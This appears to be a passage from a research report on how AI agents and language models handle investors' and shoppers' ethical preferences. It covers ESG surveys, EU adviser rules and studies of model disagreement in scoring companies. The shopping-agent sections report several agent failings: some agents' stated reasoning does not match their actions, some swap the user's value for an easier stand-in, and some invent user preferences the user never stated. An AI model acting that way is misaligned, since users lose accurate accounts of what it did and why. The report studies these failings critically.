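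Investors' answers can also change when they learn what others want. Before the Dutch vote on lending, the researchers told some randomly chosen members that a group of 49 members had discussed the question with experts for three days and recommended expansion. Support among them was 8.6 percentage points higher than among members who were told nothing. Among members who were told of the recommendation but not the three days of discussion, support was 7.6 points higher than among those told nothing, so most of the effect seems to have come from learning what other members wanted. An agent that mentions what most users choose could sway its user in the same way.

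### Commitments that last

Some investors have lasting moral views about ESG rather than ones made up on the spot. Many of Vanguard's clients answered the survey repeatedly, and Giglio and colleagues compared each answer with the same person's next one. Of those who had called ESG investing the right thing to do, 63% gave that reason again, although it appeared in only 24% of all responses. Of those who had seen no specific reason to invest in ESG, 85% still saw none. Those who expected higher returns were the least stable group, with only 37% repeating their answer. ESG funds performed poorly during these years, which gave these investors a reason to change their minds.

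The 49 Dutch members who spent three days discussing sustainable investing are a stricter test because they heard arguments and evidence that could have changed their views. At the start, two thirds had no opinion on whether the fund should do more of it. By the end, only 16.3% had no opinion, and support had risen from 23.8% to 62.8%. But the return that members would give up for social or environmental benefits did not materially change. Bauer and colleagues take this to mean that the discussion helped people apply values they already had.

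It did change how they reasoned. The share who reasoned from fixed principles, such as never owning a harmful company whatever the effect, fell from 34.9% to 9.3%, while the share who weighed consequences rose from 20.9% to 44.2%. The shift persisted for most of them a year later. The researchers think that people who know little about investing fall back on simple rules because the consequences are too hard to work out. A user who tells an agent "never buy companies that use child labour" may therefore hold a firm principle or may be using a rule of thumb for helping children. In the second case, the user might want to keep the shares of a company that is moving child workers into school.

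The evidence is limited, since only 154 of the 20,000 members the fund invited to the discussions expressed interest, and 43 completed the final survey. The organisers used outside moderators, let participants choose topics and had academic advisers help select speakers with different views. Even so, hearing experts discuss the effects of investments for three days may have taught participants to talk about effects.

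Some principles seem to resist trade-offs. In a 1997 paper, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these protected values and found that people who hold them often care little about quantity. Someone who thinks it wrong to destroy a natural forest may object as strongly to losing a small one as a large one. The investors who paid the same for 0.5 and 5 tons of CO2 might therefore have been acting on a principle, although the warm glow explains the result equally well. In later experiments by Baron and Sarah Leshner, many people relaxed such values after considering cases where the harm was very small or unlikely.

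An agent could make a similar check by describing a real company that the user's rule would exclude, explaining what selling the shares would probably achieve, and asking again some weeks later. A rule the user still endorses after this is a better basis for a veto than one the user typed once. To avoid steering the answer, the agent should give the strongest case for keeping the rule as well as the case against it.

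### The questions EU advisers must ask

The European Union has tried to write such questions into law. Since August 2022, under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1253, investment advisers and portfolio managers have had to ask clients whether they have "sustainability preferences". A client who says yes can choose one or more of three options:

- a minimum share of the money in activities that meet the EU Taxonomy, a legal classification of environmentally sustainable activities
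- a minimum share in "sustainable investments", which must contribute to an environmental or social objective, do no significant harm to any other such objective and be in companies with good governance
- products that consider "principal adverse impacts", meaning serious harm to the environment or society, with the client deciding which kinds of harm matter

None of these fits the instruction "do not invest in companies that treat their workers badly" very well. The Taxonomy classifies environmental activities and uses labour rights only as a minimum safeguard. The second option can cover social aims, but a client's request for at least 30% places no limits on the other 70%, which could include the companies they wanted to avoid. Fund managers also have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a sustainable investment, so 30% in one fund may not mean the same as 30% in another. The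 third option comes closest, because its indicators include breaches of international standards for business conduct and the pay gap between women and men. But a fund can "consider" a harm by talking to the company while keeping its shares.

The client also has to name a percentage, and few people will have one in mind. ESMA guidelines let firms offer standard minimum percentages. The research on constructed preferences suggests that the percentages a firm offers will affect the answers. A client who sees 5%, 10% and 15% on a form will probably choose a lower figure than one who sees 20%, 40% and 60%.

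Many clients probably lack the knowledge needed to answer the questions. Most of the Dutch members in the discussions rated their knowledge of investing as below average, and some members in earlier focus groups had not known that the fund invested their contributions. Such members would struggle to say what share of their savings should meet the Taxonomy's criteria. The European Commission reviewed the disclosure rules that the second and third options rely on, and found the resulting documents too long and complex for investors to understand and compare products easily.

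If no product matches a client's preferences, the adviser cannot legally present another product as if it did. The client may relax the preferences, and the adviser must keep a record of that decision. An agent could follow the same rule and tell the user when it has found nothing that meets their criteria, instead of quietly loosening the criteria.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simpler categories for funds: "sustainable", "transition" for investments in companies that are still improving, and "ESG basics". The proposal would also remove the legal definition of a sustainable investment, so the questions to clients would have to change. The new law would apply 18 months after it enters into force, so the categories could not apply before mid-2027. Funds in all three categories would have to exclude companies that violate human rights. A client concerned about workers would then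 get a basic exclusion without naming a percentage, but someone would still have to decide which companies had committed violations.

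## Tests of language models that score companies

ESG raters differ in their definitions, indicators and data all at once. Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can give each one the same text and instructions and see how much disagreement remains. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) ran this test in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, using seven models and 1,946 earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with financial analysts.

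### Seven models read the same calls

The 2024 calls came from 501 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The researchers used only the managers' unscripted answers to analysts' questions, which averaged about 3,900 words per call. They tested one inexpensive model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, because research on this scale generally relies on such models. Each model received the same definition, scale and output format, and had to return a score, a confidence level from 0 to 1 and a short justification. The models had no access to the web or other tools.

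Some of the thirteen measures are close to attributes an ESG rater would judge, though none is an ESG rating. "Respect" covers an emphasis on people, inclusion, wellbeing and fair treatment, and "integrity" covers ethics, compliance and transparency. The scores are based on what managers said on a call, so a company could score well on respect and still treat its workers badly.

For each measure, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means two models put the calls in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The average over all thirteen measures was 0.52. The table shows eight of the measures.

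| Measure | Average rank correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (how positive the answers are) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Political risk | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Respect | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Specificity ratio (a counting task) | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

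Respect and integrity, the two measures closest to ethical conduct, had less agreement than any others except the counting task.

The choice of model could also change a study's conclusion. When the researchers tested how share prices moved after calls with higher climate risk scores, they found a clear negative relationship using Alibaba's model and none using the other six.

### How much depends on the model

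To see where the differences came from, Boustanifar and Mansouri treated the score that model $m$ gives to call $i$ as a sum:

$$\text{score}_{im} = \mu + a_i + g_m + e_{im}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far the models together score call $i$ above or below that average, and $g_m$ is how much higher or lower model $m$ scores in general. The remainder, $e_{im}$, is the part of the score specific to that model and that call.

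On average, differences between the calls accounted for 34.4% of the variation in scores, and the tendency of some models to give higher scores than others accounted for 33.4%. Neither explained the remaining 32.2%. The calls accounted for 74% of the variation in sentiment scores, but only 21% for respect and 13% for integrity. For integrity, the models' tendency to score high or low accounted for 59%, so a company's integrity score depended far more on which model an investor used than on what its managers said.

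On a call in November 2024, managers of the electronics retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model cited that discussion and gave the company 0.75 for political risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of 0.00. The other models' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.70.

Boustanifar and Mansouri's written instructions listed tariffs as an example of political risk and reserved a score of exactly 0.00 for texts with no explicit reference to political risk. The zero therefore looks like a failure to apply the written definition, although Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that the models had different implicit definitions. People could reasonably disagree about whether the tariffs deserved 0.3 or 0.7, but a user who had written tariffs into the criteria would still have got the zero.

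Alibaba's and Anthropic's models gave a political risk score of 0.00 to more than 99% of the calls, while the other five gave nonzero scores to between 12% and 42% of them. The researchers left both models out of their political risk results, so the correlation of 0.52 covers only the other five.

The disagreement does not seem to come mainly from ambiguous calls, which should have made human experts disagree more too. After the calls on which the models disagreed, analysts' forecasts were no more dispersed or inaccurate than usual, and trading was no heavier. Different training periods do not explain the disagreement either. OpenAI's and Mistral's models both had training data up to October 2023, but their scores correlated at 0.62, the same as their average correlation with Google's model, whose data ran 15 months longer.

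### Counting rules and stated confidence

Models agreed less on how specific the answers were when they followed a precise rule than when they gave a general impression. For the rule, called the specificity ratio, each model had to count the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and durations, and divide the total by the number of words. The average correlation between models was 0.23 for the ratios and 0.54 for the general impressions.

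The models made errors in both steps of the calculation. The median number of items per call was 12 for OpenAI's model and 100 for Google's. The models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true count to more than twice that count. DeepSeek's model estimated the number of words by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. If a call has 4,000 words and 100 specific items, the correct ratio is 2.5%, but a model that finds every item and counts only 400 words will report 25%.

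When the researchers substituted the true word counts, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47. An agent that can run ordinary software could make the same correction, since any word processor counts words exactly. The remaining disagreement is over what counts as an item, which the agent would still have to decide.

The models' confidence ratings did not show which scores to trust. About 30% of all scores came with a confidence of exactly 0.80. The average correlation between pairs of models fell from 0.52 to 0.48 when both models' confidence was at or above its usual level, and to 0.33 under the strictest cut-off. Part of this fall may be an artefact, because confidence was often highest for calls scored at zero, and there is little to rank when scores are nearly identical. But confidence also had almost no relation to how far a model's score was from the average of all seven models.

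Confidence was more useful when combined with agreement. Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, had three inexpensive models sort 6,000 Korean sentences into environmental, social, governance and irrelevant, and compared the results with ESG experts' labels.

| Labels accepted | Share of sentences | Match with experts |
|---|---|---|
| All labels from a single model | 100% | 79–80% |
| Unanimous labels with confidence of at least 0.70 | 86% | 86% |
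| Unanimous labels with confidence of at least 0.90 | 42% | 95% |

The stated confidence of OpenAI's model alone differed from its accuracy by about nine percentage points on average, mostly because the model was overconfident. For unanimous labels with high confidence, the gap was about one point.

The strict rule leaves more than half of the sentences unlabelled, presumably the harder ones. Lee and Kim tried giving these to a stronger model, which read the three models' arguments before deciding. Across all 6,000 sentences, the labels then matched the experts' 82.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for a simpler way of combining several models. The alternative is to pay experts to label the remaining sentences. When Lee and Kim used the method on about 18,000 English sentences from company reports, the strict rule sent 49% of them to experts and the looser rule sent 12.7%. They estimate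 savings of 54% and 84%, respectively, compared with labelling everything by hand.

Sorting sentences is easier than scoring companies, because the model only has to decide what a sentence is about. Even so, some errors came from how the categories were defined. One company promised to "create value for a sustainable future together with all stakeholders". The experts' rules put this under governance because it expresses responsibility towards stakeholders, but the stronger model classified it as irrelevant because it described no concrete action. An investor might well agree with the model's classification.

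### What averaging several models can fix

Averaging scores from several models reduces the influence of any one of them. Let $T$ be the share of variation that comes from the text, $M$ the share from the models' general generosity and $R$ the remainder. For an average of $k$ models, Boustanifar and Mansouri use two standard formulas:

$$\text{reliability of rankings} = \frac{T}{T + R/k}$$

$$\text{reliability of levels} = \frac{T}{T + (M + R)/k}$$

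Generosity appears only in the second formula because a model that scores every company 0.1 too high changes the scores but not their order. With the average shares and seven models, the reliability of rankings is 34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2/7), or about 0.88, and the reliability of levels is 34.4 / (34.4 + 65.6/7), or about 0.79. The table gives the same calculation for fewer models and for the respect measure.

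| Number of models | Rankings, average shares | Levels, average shares | Rankings, respect | Levels, respect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The paper's own averages for seven models are lower, at 0.84 and 0.72, because Boustanifar and Mansouri apply the formulas to each measure separately and then average the results, which gives the poor measures more influence. They use 0.80 as a demanding standard, which ten of the thirteen measures meet for rankings and five meet for levels. According to the formula, the respect measure would need seven models to reach 0.80 for rankings and sixteen for levels.

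Models that rank companies identically can still lead to different exclusions if an investor excludes companies below a fixed score. Suppose the cut-off for respect is 0.50, and one group of models gives an airline 0.45, a bank 0.55 and a retailer 0.65. A second group gives each company 0.10 more. The rankings are the same, but only the first group's scores put the airline below the cut-off. An agent that switched to a new model could therefore change its user's portfolio even if the companies and criteria stayed the same. Excluding the lowest-ranked company would give the same result with both groups, but a relative rule fits an instruction about bad treatment less well.

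Kokubu (2026), in *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, found a similar contrast with more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Four models read selected passages from the reports of ten Japanese companies and scored each company from 1 to 5 on its emission targets, its tracking of progress and its use of external standards. The models ranked the companies similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.71, but agreed less on the scores themselves. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement on scores beyond chance, averaged only 0.44, partly because DeepSeek's model scored about 0.4 points higher than the others.

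The study is very small, with 120 scores from a single run of each model. A correlation of 0.71 across ten companies is compatible with a true value between about 0.15 and 0.93. The average score was 4.35 out of 5, which left little room for large disagreements, and kappa tends to be low when most scores are nearly the same. The published figures also seem to contain an error, since Toyota has an average of 5.00 but some spread between the models, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 5. The study still suggests that better models and narrow criteria do not remove differences in how generously models score.

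Kokubu mainly asked whether a model that reasons at length before answering is worth using. GPT-5.5 in this mode cost about 5.6 times as much per company as the other three models together, and its scores were within one point of theirs in 98% of comparisons. However, the models came from different developers, and without expert scores the comparison cannot show which were more accurate.

The averaging formulas rest on the doubtful assumption that the models' errors are independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested models on legal questions, reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

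A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly and the best single model answered 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so averaging could become less useful as models improve.

If all seven models misread a call in the same way, the formulas include the misreading in $T$, the variation that comes from the text, and the scores look more reliable than they are.

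### Newer models agree somewhat more

The seven models in the main test were inexpensive and are now old, so Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls on three of the measures with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Measure | Correlation between the older OpenAI and Google models | Correlation between the newer ones |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
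| Management clarity | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Results improved most on the counting task. The newer models' estimates of a call's length ranged from about half the true word count to the full count, and their ratios came closer to those from a conventional program that applies the same rule. The models became more accurate on this measure as well as more alike, but 0.61 is still low for a task with a correct answer.

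The retest left out respect, integrity and political risk, the measures that matter most to an ethical investor. The older OpenAI and Google models had also agreed with each other more than the average pair on all three measures, so the other five developers' models might have changed by a different amount. The newer models were also not their developers' best. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Terra as a balanced model for everyday work, below the flagship Sol, and *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes Flash as Google's smallest line.

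Stronger models disagree on other tasks too. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that leading models with similar accuracy on two reasoning tests gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, three leading models used the same written criteria to score how exposed various jobs are to AI. The highest of their average scores was 3.6 times the lowest. A similar difference in score levels makes exclusion thresholds unstable.

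### A shared lean towards ESG

Models that score texts differently can still give similar answers to general questions about ESG. Li and Yu gave language models the questions that Edmans and colleagues had asked fund managers and those that Giglio and colleagues had asked Vanguard's clients. They told each model to answer as a fund manager or an American private investor, and collected 100 answers to each question. The paper refers to ten models, although its tables list twelve.

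| Question | Human average | Model average |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of environmental and social performance among six sources of company value (1 is the most important) | 5.01 | 4.63 |
| Financial importance of eight environmental and social issues (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| Expected returns of companies that perform well on these issues (-2 to +2) | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Would accept no loss of return to improve this performance | 33% | 0% |
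| Highly concerned about climate change | 49% | 100% |

The first four human figures come from fund managers and the last from private investors. The models also predicted that ESG funds would trail the stock market by 0.2 percentage points a year, while private investors expected 1.9 points.

The models' lean was stronger on the environment than on most social issues. They rated the financial importance of greenhouse gas emissions at 3.41, compared with the managers' 2.50, but rated the treatment of suppliers at 2.36, close to the managers' 2.31. An agent that chooses its own weights might therefore favour a company with low emissions over one with decent suppliers, even for a user who cares more about workers.

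Li and Yu describe the models' views as highly uniform, but they used settings that make a model's answers nearly identical each time, so 100 answers from one model vary much less than answers from 100 investors would. The models also differed clearly from one another. Claude 3 Haiku always accepted a loss of 11 to 50 basis points a year (0.11% to 0.50%), while GPT-4 Turbo always answered that no sacrifice was necessary. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked environmental and social performance below the managers' average, which suggests that the lean towards ESG may be weakening in some newer models. However, the older GPT models leaned further towards ESG when Li and Yu gave them no role, and users may not give their agents a role either.

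Li and Yu then looked for effects on financial analysts. They ran 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 through a program that detects AI-written text, which flagged 105 of them. Of the 811 analysts, 59 had at least one flagged report. The companies these analysts recommended buying had an average MSCI score of 4.17 before the analyst's first flagged report and 4.52 afterwards. Compared with other analysts who covered the same companies, these analysts became more favourable in their recommendations to companies with high ESG scores relative to those with low ones.

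The effect is small. On a five-step scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", Li and Yu's estimates imply that a company with an average MSCI score received a recommendation about 0.06 steps less favourable than before, and a company near the top 5% received one about 0.10 steps more favourable.

It is also uncertain whether AI caused the change. The detector can wrongly flag up to 0.5% of human-written reports. In a sample of this size, that would be about 160 reports, more than it flagged in total. Its actual error rate may be much lower, but some of the 59 analysts may never have used AI. The analysts who used it chose when to start, and may have done so because they were beginning to write more about ESG. About 70% of the flagged reports discussed ESG, compared with 35.5% of the others.

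### Why agreement does not show validity

Two models can give a value the same importance and still score a company differently. Both might give great importance to the fair treatment of employees, but when a manager says that the company is "taking a hard look at headcount", one might classify this as a lack of respect and the other as a neutral remark about costs. In the terms used for ESG raters, the models would differ in measurement but not in weight.

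A test of agreement can also miss a bias that the models share. If every model scores every company 0.1 too high, neither the rankings nor the breakdown of variation in scores will change. If the bias favours some companies over others, it can even increase agreement. Suppose a bank treats its staff worse than an airline does, but its managers talk a lot about sustainability. Two models that reward such talk may both rank the bank above the airline, and their agreement will look like evidence that the ranking is right.

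Models can agree and still be wrong. When all three of Lee and Kim's models chose the same label, it differed from the experts' label about 13% of the time. Boustanifar and Mansouri's seven models agreed most on sentiment, but the average of their sentiment scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with a standard measure that counts positive and negative words. Counting words is a crude way to judge tone, so the models may well be better at it. Their agreement with one another doesn't show whether they are, but a comparison with careful human readers could.

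The average correlation of 0.52 between models is close to the 0.54 that Berg and colleagues found between ESG raters, probably by coincidence. The 0.54 compares overall ratings from raters who chose their own definitions and evidence. The 0.52 averages rank correlations for thirteen separate measures, most of which have little to do with ESG, and the models all had the same definitions and text. The average also depends on which measures the researchers included, and would be 0.47 without sentiment and innovation.

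## Experiments with shopping agents given a user's values

A language model that scores a company works from text somebody has already chosen. A shopping agent also has to find the options and decide which details to open and when to stop looking, and it can lose track of the user's values at each of these steps.

Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, tested this on working copies of six websites, including Amazon, Google Flights, Yelp and Airbnb. The 14 tasks included buying milk or shoes, booking a flight and picking a coffee shop. Three of the four agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, and the fourth was OpenAI's web agent, Operator. All four are now well behind the best models.

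### Shopping for Sarah

Each agent acted for "Sarah", a 30-year-old. In some runs, she held one broad value in her daily life: universalism, frugality, convenience, conformity, tradition or innovation. Universalism, which the instruction defined as understanding, tolerance and protection for the welfare of all people and for nature, comes closest to an ethical shopper's concerns. In other runs, she had a narrower preference, such as vegan products, luxury or support for local businesses, and in some the agent received no guidance. The researchers kept the 427 runs in which the agent reached the final page, of which 220 had a value, 152 a preference and 55 neither.

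The instructions changed what the agents bought. Agents given universalism as a value moved towards organic products, and those given tradition moved towards family-owned businesses. Broad values led agents to spell out an interpretation first. One reasoned that tradition meant looking for family-owned or long-established cafés. Narrow preferences led more directly to a filter or a search term such as "discount headphones".

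Agents with no guidance favoured cheap and highly rated products. All the milk and headphones they bought came from the cheapest 40% of the options. The evidence is limited because the 55 runs covered 14 tasks and four agents, or about one run per combination. Still, an agent will probably choose products by price and ratings if the user forgets to mention workers.

### Stand-ins and early stopping

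Agents often replaced a value with something easier to find on the page. They treated a brand's durability as a sign of universalism and justified organic milk by calling it innovative. An agent looking for vegan food took the word "vegetarian" in a café review as an encouraging sign. In the shopping tasks, agents tended to stop searching once they found a product they could justify.

The agents' actions sometimes didn't match their stated reasons. Agents shopping for a user who valued tradition wrote that they would look for an old or family-owned café, then filtered for ratings above four stars and chose the first result.

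Badges for discounts, bestsellers and popular choices seemed to shorten the searches. The table shows the average number of steps in runs where the agent was given a user's value.

| Agent | Tasks without badges | Tasks with badges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Operator | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The difference for Operator could be due to chance. The badges appeared on only six of the 14 tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, although the gap remained after the researchers controlled for task type. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) uses a cleaner design that randomises prices, ratings, badges and the order of products.

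In the headphones task, agents meant to shop frugally consistently chose the first product with a discount badge, even when comparable headphones without a badge cost less. Newer models differ widely in how they respond to such cues. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 shopping runs, though Claude Opus never did.

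Runs that matched the user's value took about 1.8 more steps than runs that went against it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues report an effect size of 0.13 and describe the link between steps and matching as medium to large. But their published test statistic implies an effect size of about 0.03, so how well a run matched the value accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in steps. Making agents search longer might therefore help only a little.

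Some of these failures resemble disagreements between ESG raters. Two agents differ in scope if one takes universalism to cover emissions and the other takes it to cover working conditions. They differ in measurement if both consider environmental harm, but one judges it by durability and the other by an organic label. The researchers list longer-lasting products among the reasonable ways to express universalism, but the durability of a pair of shoes gives no information about the factory where they were made.

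A rater scores every company on its list, but an agent that stops at the first acceptable product never scores the rest. Suppose a site lists 20 pairs of shoes in random order, and an agent could justify buying five of them. If the agent buys the first of those five it sees, it will buy the best pair only a fifth of the time. Two agents with identical attributes, indicators and weights could also buy different shoes because they saw them in a different order.

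An agent can also choose a criterion after seeing the product. It might interpret universalism as durability if the first pair of shoes has a tough sole, or as a concern with farming methods if the pair is organic cotton, so it can justify almost any purchase. Stopping the search early is harmless if the user only wants to rule something out and the agent checks for it properly, because the first product that passes is then good enough.

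*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found the same pattern in a simulated market where businesses send offers to agents. Every model strongly favoured the first offer, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. *PriceBench* (2026) summarises the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

Agents may also skip details that are hard to look up. In *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The agents found the lowest unit price less often when the instruction was vague and inspecting products carried an artificial cost. A unit price is much easier to find than a supplier's safety record, so the problem is probably worse for ethical criteria.

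### Preferences that emerge during the search

Sarah's value was fixed and stated at the start, but real shoppers leave things out and change their minds. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on four types of preference in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. A second language model plays the user and reveals each preference only under set conditions.

In one scenario, the user has moved to a plant-based diet and wants protein powder for under $45. It must be free of dairy and gluten. The user would prefer it to be non-GMO, and wants strawberry but will accept vanilla if there is no strawberry. The user mentions a preferred pack size only if the agent brings it up.

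The table shows the range of scores across five models, counting only scenarios in which the agent completed the task. A score of 1 means the agent's choice fully met the preferences of that type.

| Type of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated and firm | A shoe size | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Unstated and flexible | Non-GMO ingredients | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
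| Unachievable | A colour that is out of stock | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered by what the agent finds | A carbon-fibre plate in running shoes | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

The scores for flexible preferences look high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. For unachievable preferences, the agent has to discover the problem, tell the user and find out what they would accept instead. The paper calls triggered preferences the hardest type for every model in both settings, but in travel three of the five models did slightly worse on unachievable ones. The shopping scores for triggered preferences are imprecise because the 100 scenarios contain only about 35 such preferences.

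Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, met every preference in 26% of the shopping scenarios and 21% of the travel scenarios. Instructing it to consider what it did not know about the user raised the shopping figure to 29% but lowered the travel figure to 19%.

The agents sent their users few messages. DeepSeek's model sent none in at least half of the shopping scenarios it completed, yet it scored 0.71 on firm preferences that the user had not stated, presumably because many products happened to suit the user. An agent is less likely to choose a suitable product by chance if few products meet an ethical standard.

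Triggered preferences matter for ethical shopping because people often know little about how companies make their products. Someone buying chocolate may never have thought about who harvests the cocoa, but may care a great deal once the agent mentions child labour. The agent cannot discover this preference by asking what the user wants, and it will not find the information it needs to raise the issue if it stops searching at the first well-rated bar.

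### Learning from corrections

An agent could also learn a user's preferences over the course of many purchases. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written memory for each user. The agent could ask one question before a purchase, and the user corrected it afterwards if it chose wrongly.

In the shopping experiment, 20 simulated users each had preferences about products such as televisions, laptops and cameras. The agent chose one of three products or bought nothing. A product was acceptable only if all three of its listed features were acceptable. The unacceptable products often had several attractive features and one unacceptable one. After a learning period, the researchers tested the agents on new purchases without feedback. They then changed the users' preferences, let the agents learn again and repeated the test.

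| Agent | Correct choices, original preferences | Correct choices, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28% | 27% |
| Questions before buying | 34% | 56% |
| Corrections after buying | 39% | 67% |
| Both | 41% | 70% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so agents without a memory learned almost nothing useful. Asking questions helps when an agent detects that it lacks information. An agent that is confident in outdated information won't ask, so corrections help in that case.

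Liang and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of mistakes. Suppose a user makes $T$ purchases and changes their preferences $K$ times, and a share $\gamma$ of the purchases is ambiguous. If the agent asks $k$ questions before each ambiguous purchase, and each answer cuts the remaining chance of error to $1/m$ of what it was, the expected number of mistakes is at most about

$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

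With 100 purchases, 50 of them ambiguous, two changes of preference and two questions with $m = 3$, this gives 2 + 50/9, or fewer than eight mistakes.

The result assumes that users answer truthfully and that they notice and correct mistakes. This is reasonable for the features in the experiment, such as the position of a laptop's webcam. But a user will not learn whether a factory was safe by wearing its shoes for a year. If the agent has judged factories by a poor indicator, the user will not know to correct it, and its memory will stay unchanged.

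None of this work on learning tests ethical preferences, and neither does *Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). In that study, agents had to find users' preferences about matters such as brand, size and material in long records of past conversations, then choose from about 1.2 million real products. GPT-5 succeeded less than 70% of the time. It often recommended products without checking their attributes or seller, and it sometimes invented user preferences. In an ethical version of the task, invented preferences could lead an agent to boycott companies for reasons the user does not hold.

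### What simulated shops leave out

Most of these tests treat the product listing as accurate. *RealWorldShop* (2026) takes its products from real online shops and keeps their titles, categories, attributes, prices, descriptions and delivery information. An agent can use such data to check a colour or a price, but not whether a supplier's workers are safe.

Environmental labels on real products can be misleading. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025) cites a 2022 check by Australia's consumer regulator, which found that 57% of 247 businesses made misleading environmental claims. An international check in 2020 found misleading green claims on 40% of about 500 websites. Regulators may have chosen businesses and websites they already suspected, so the rates could be lower elsewhere. If an experiment counts buying an "eco-friendly" product as a success, an agent that buys a falsely labelled product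 scores as well as one that buys a truthfully labelled product.

Better evidence is often missing as well. *LLMGreenRec* (2026) describes a system for recommending greener products and lists the lack of standardised data on how green products are as a key limitation. In *EmeraldMind* (2025), Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues describe a tool they built that compares companies' sustainability claims with evidence and withholds judgement when it cannot verify them. An agent could use something similar, but the tool takes its evidence from companies' own ESG reports, which have the same gaps that cause problems for ESG raters.

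Simulated users are also more consistent than real people. In *ACCORD*, another call to a language model checks each of the simulated user's replies for consistency and can have it rewritten up to five times. Real people can reverse a preference when the question changes form, as the experiments with bets and road safety showed. *ACCORD* warns that real users are noisier and that better scores may not make them more satisfied.

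In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave each person's profile and tasks to a simulated shopper. The simulated shoppers closely matched people's decisions about whether to buy anything, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product, which is the choice that matters to an ethical shopper. Matching someone's exact choice among thousands of products is a hard test, though, and two similar people might fail it too.

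### A test with real "Made in USA" claims

There seems to be no published test of whether agents can shop by real ethical labels such as Fairtrade. The closest is *Made in America, Hidden by AI*, a study of a supply-chain claim. Meyer and Harris (2026) asked Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky, both already in public use, about products "made in the USA".

Small changes in wording affected the answers. According to PPC Land, Alexa said it had no access to the information when the researchers asked for boots or fly-fishing reels "made in the USA", but listed American products when they asked for items "in the USA". The Wall Street Journal Leadership Institute reproduced the pattern, and Sparky was also inconsistent.

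Inside Retail's *Amazon, Walmart AI detect 'made in USA' fraud but do not flag* reports that the assistants, when asked, could often spot false "made in USA" claims that contradicted other information on the page, but that the retailers did not use this ability to act against such listings. When the researchers asked why, the assistants gave business reasons. Those answers are weak evidence of the companies' motives, since a language model can produce a plausible reason without any information about the real one. Amazon disputes the Columbia report's conclusions, according to *Columbia report questions how Amazon, Walmart AI shopping tools handle* (Callahan, 2026).

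A contradiction within one listing is an easy case because the agent already has both pieces of evidence. To check a claim about fair wages, the agent would usually have to look beyond the shop's website, and the shop that runs the agent may have little reason to make it do so.

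## Share voting by policy menu and by AI

Fund companies already turn investors' values into decisions on a large scale when they vote shares. People who own shares directly can vote at a company's annual meeting, usually by telling a proxy how to vote for them. They vote on board members, executive pay, and proposals from other shareholders, such as a request for a report on human rights. People who invest through a fund normally have no vote, because the fund owns the shares and its manager votes them.

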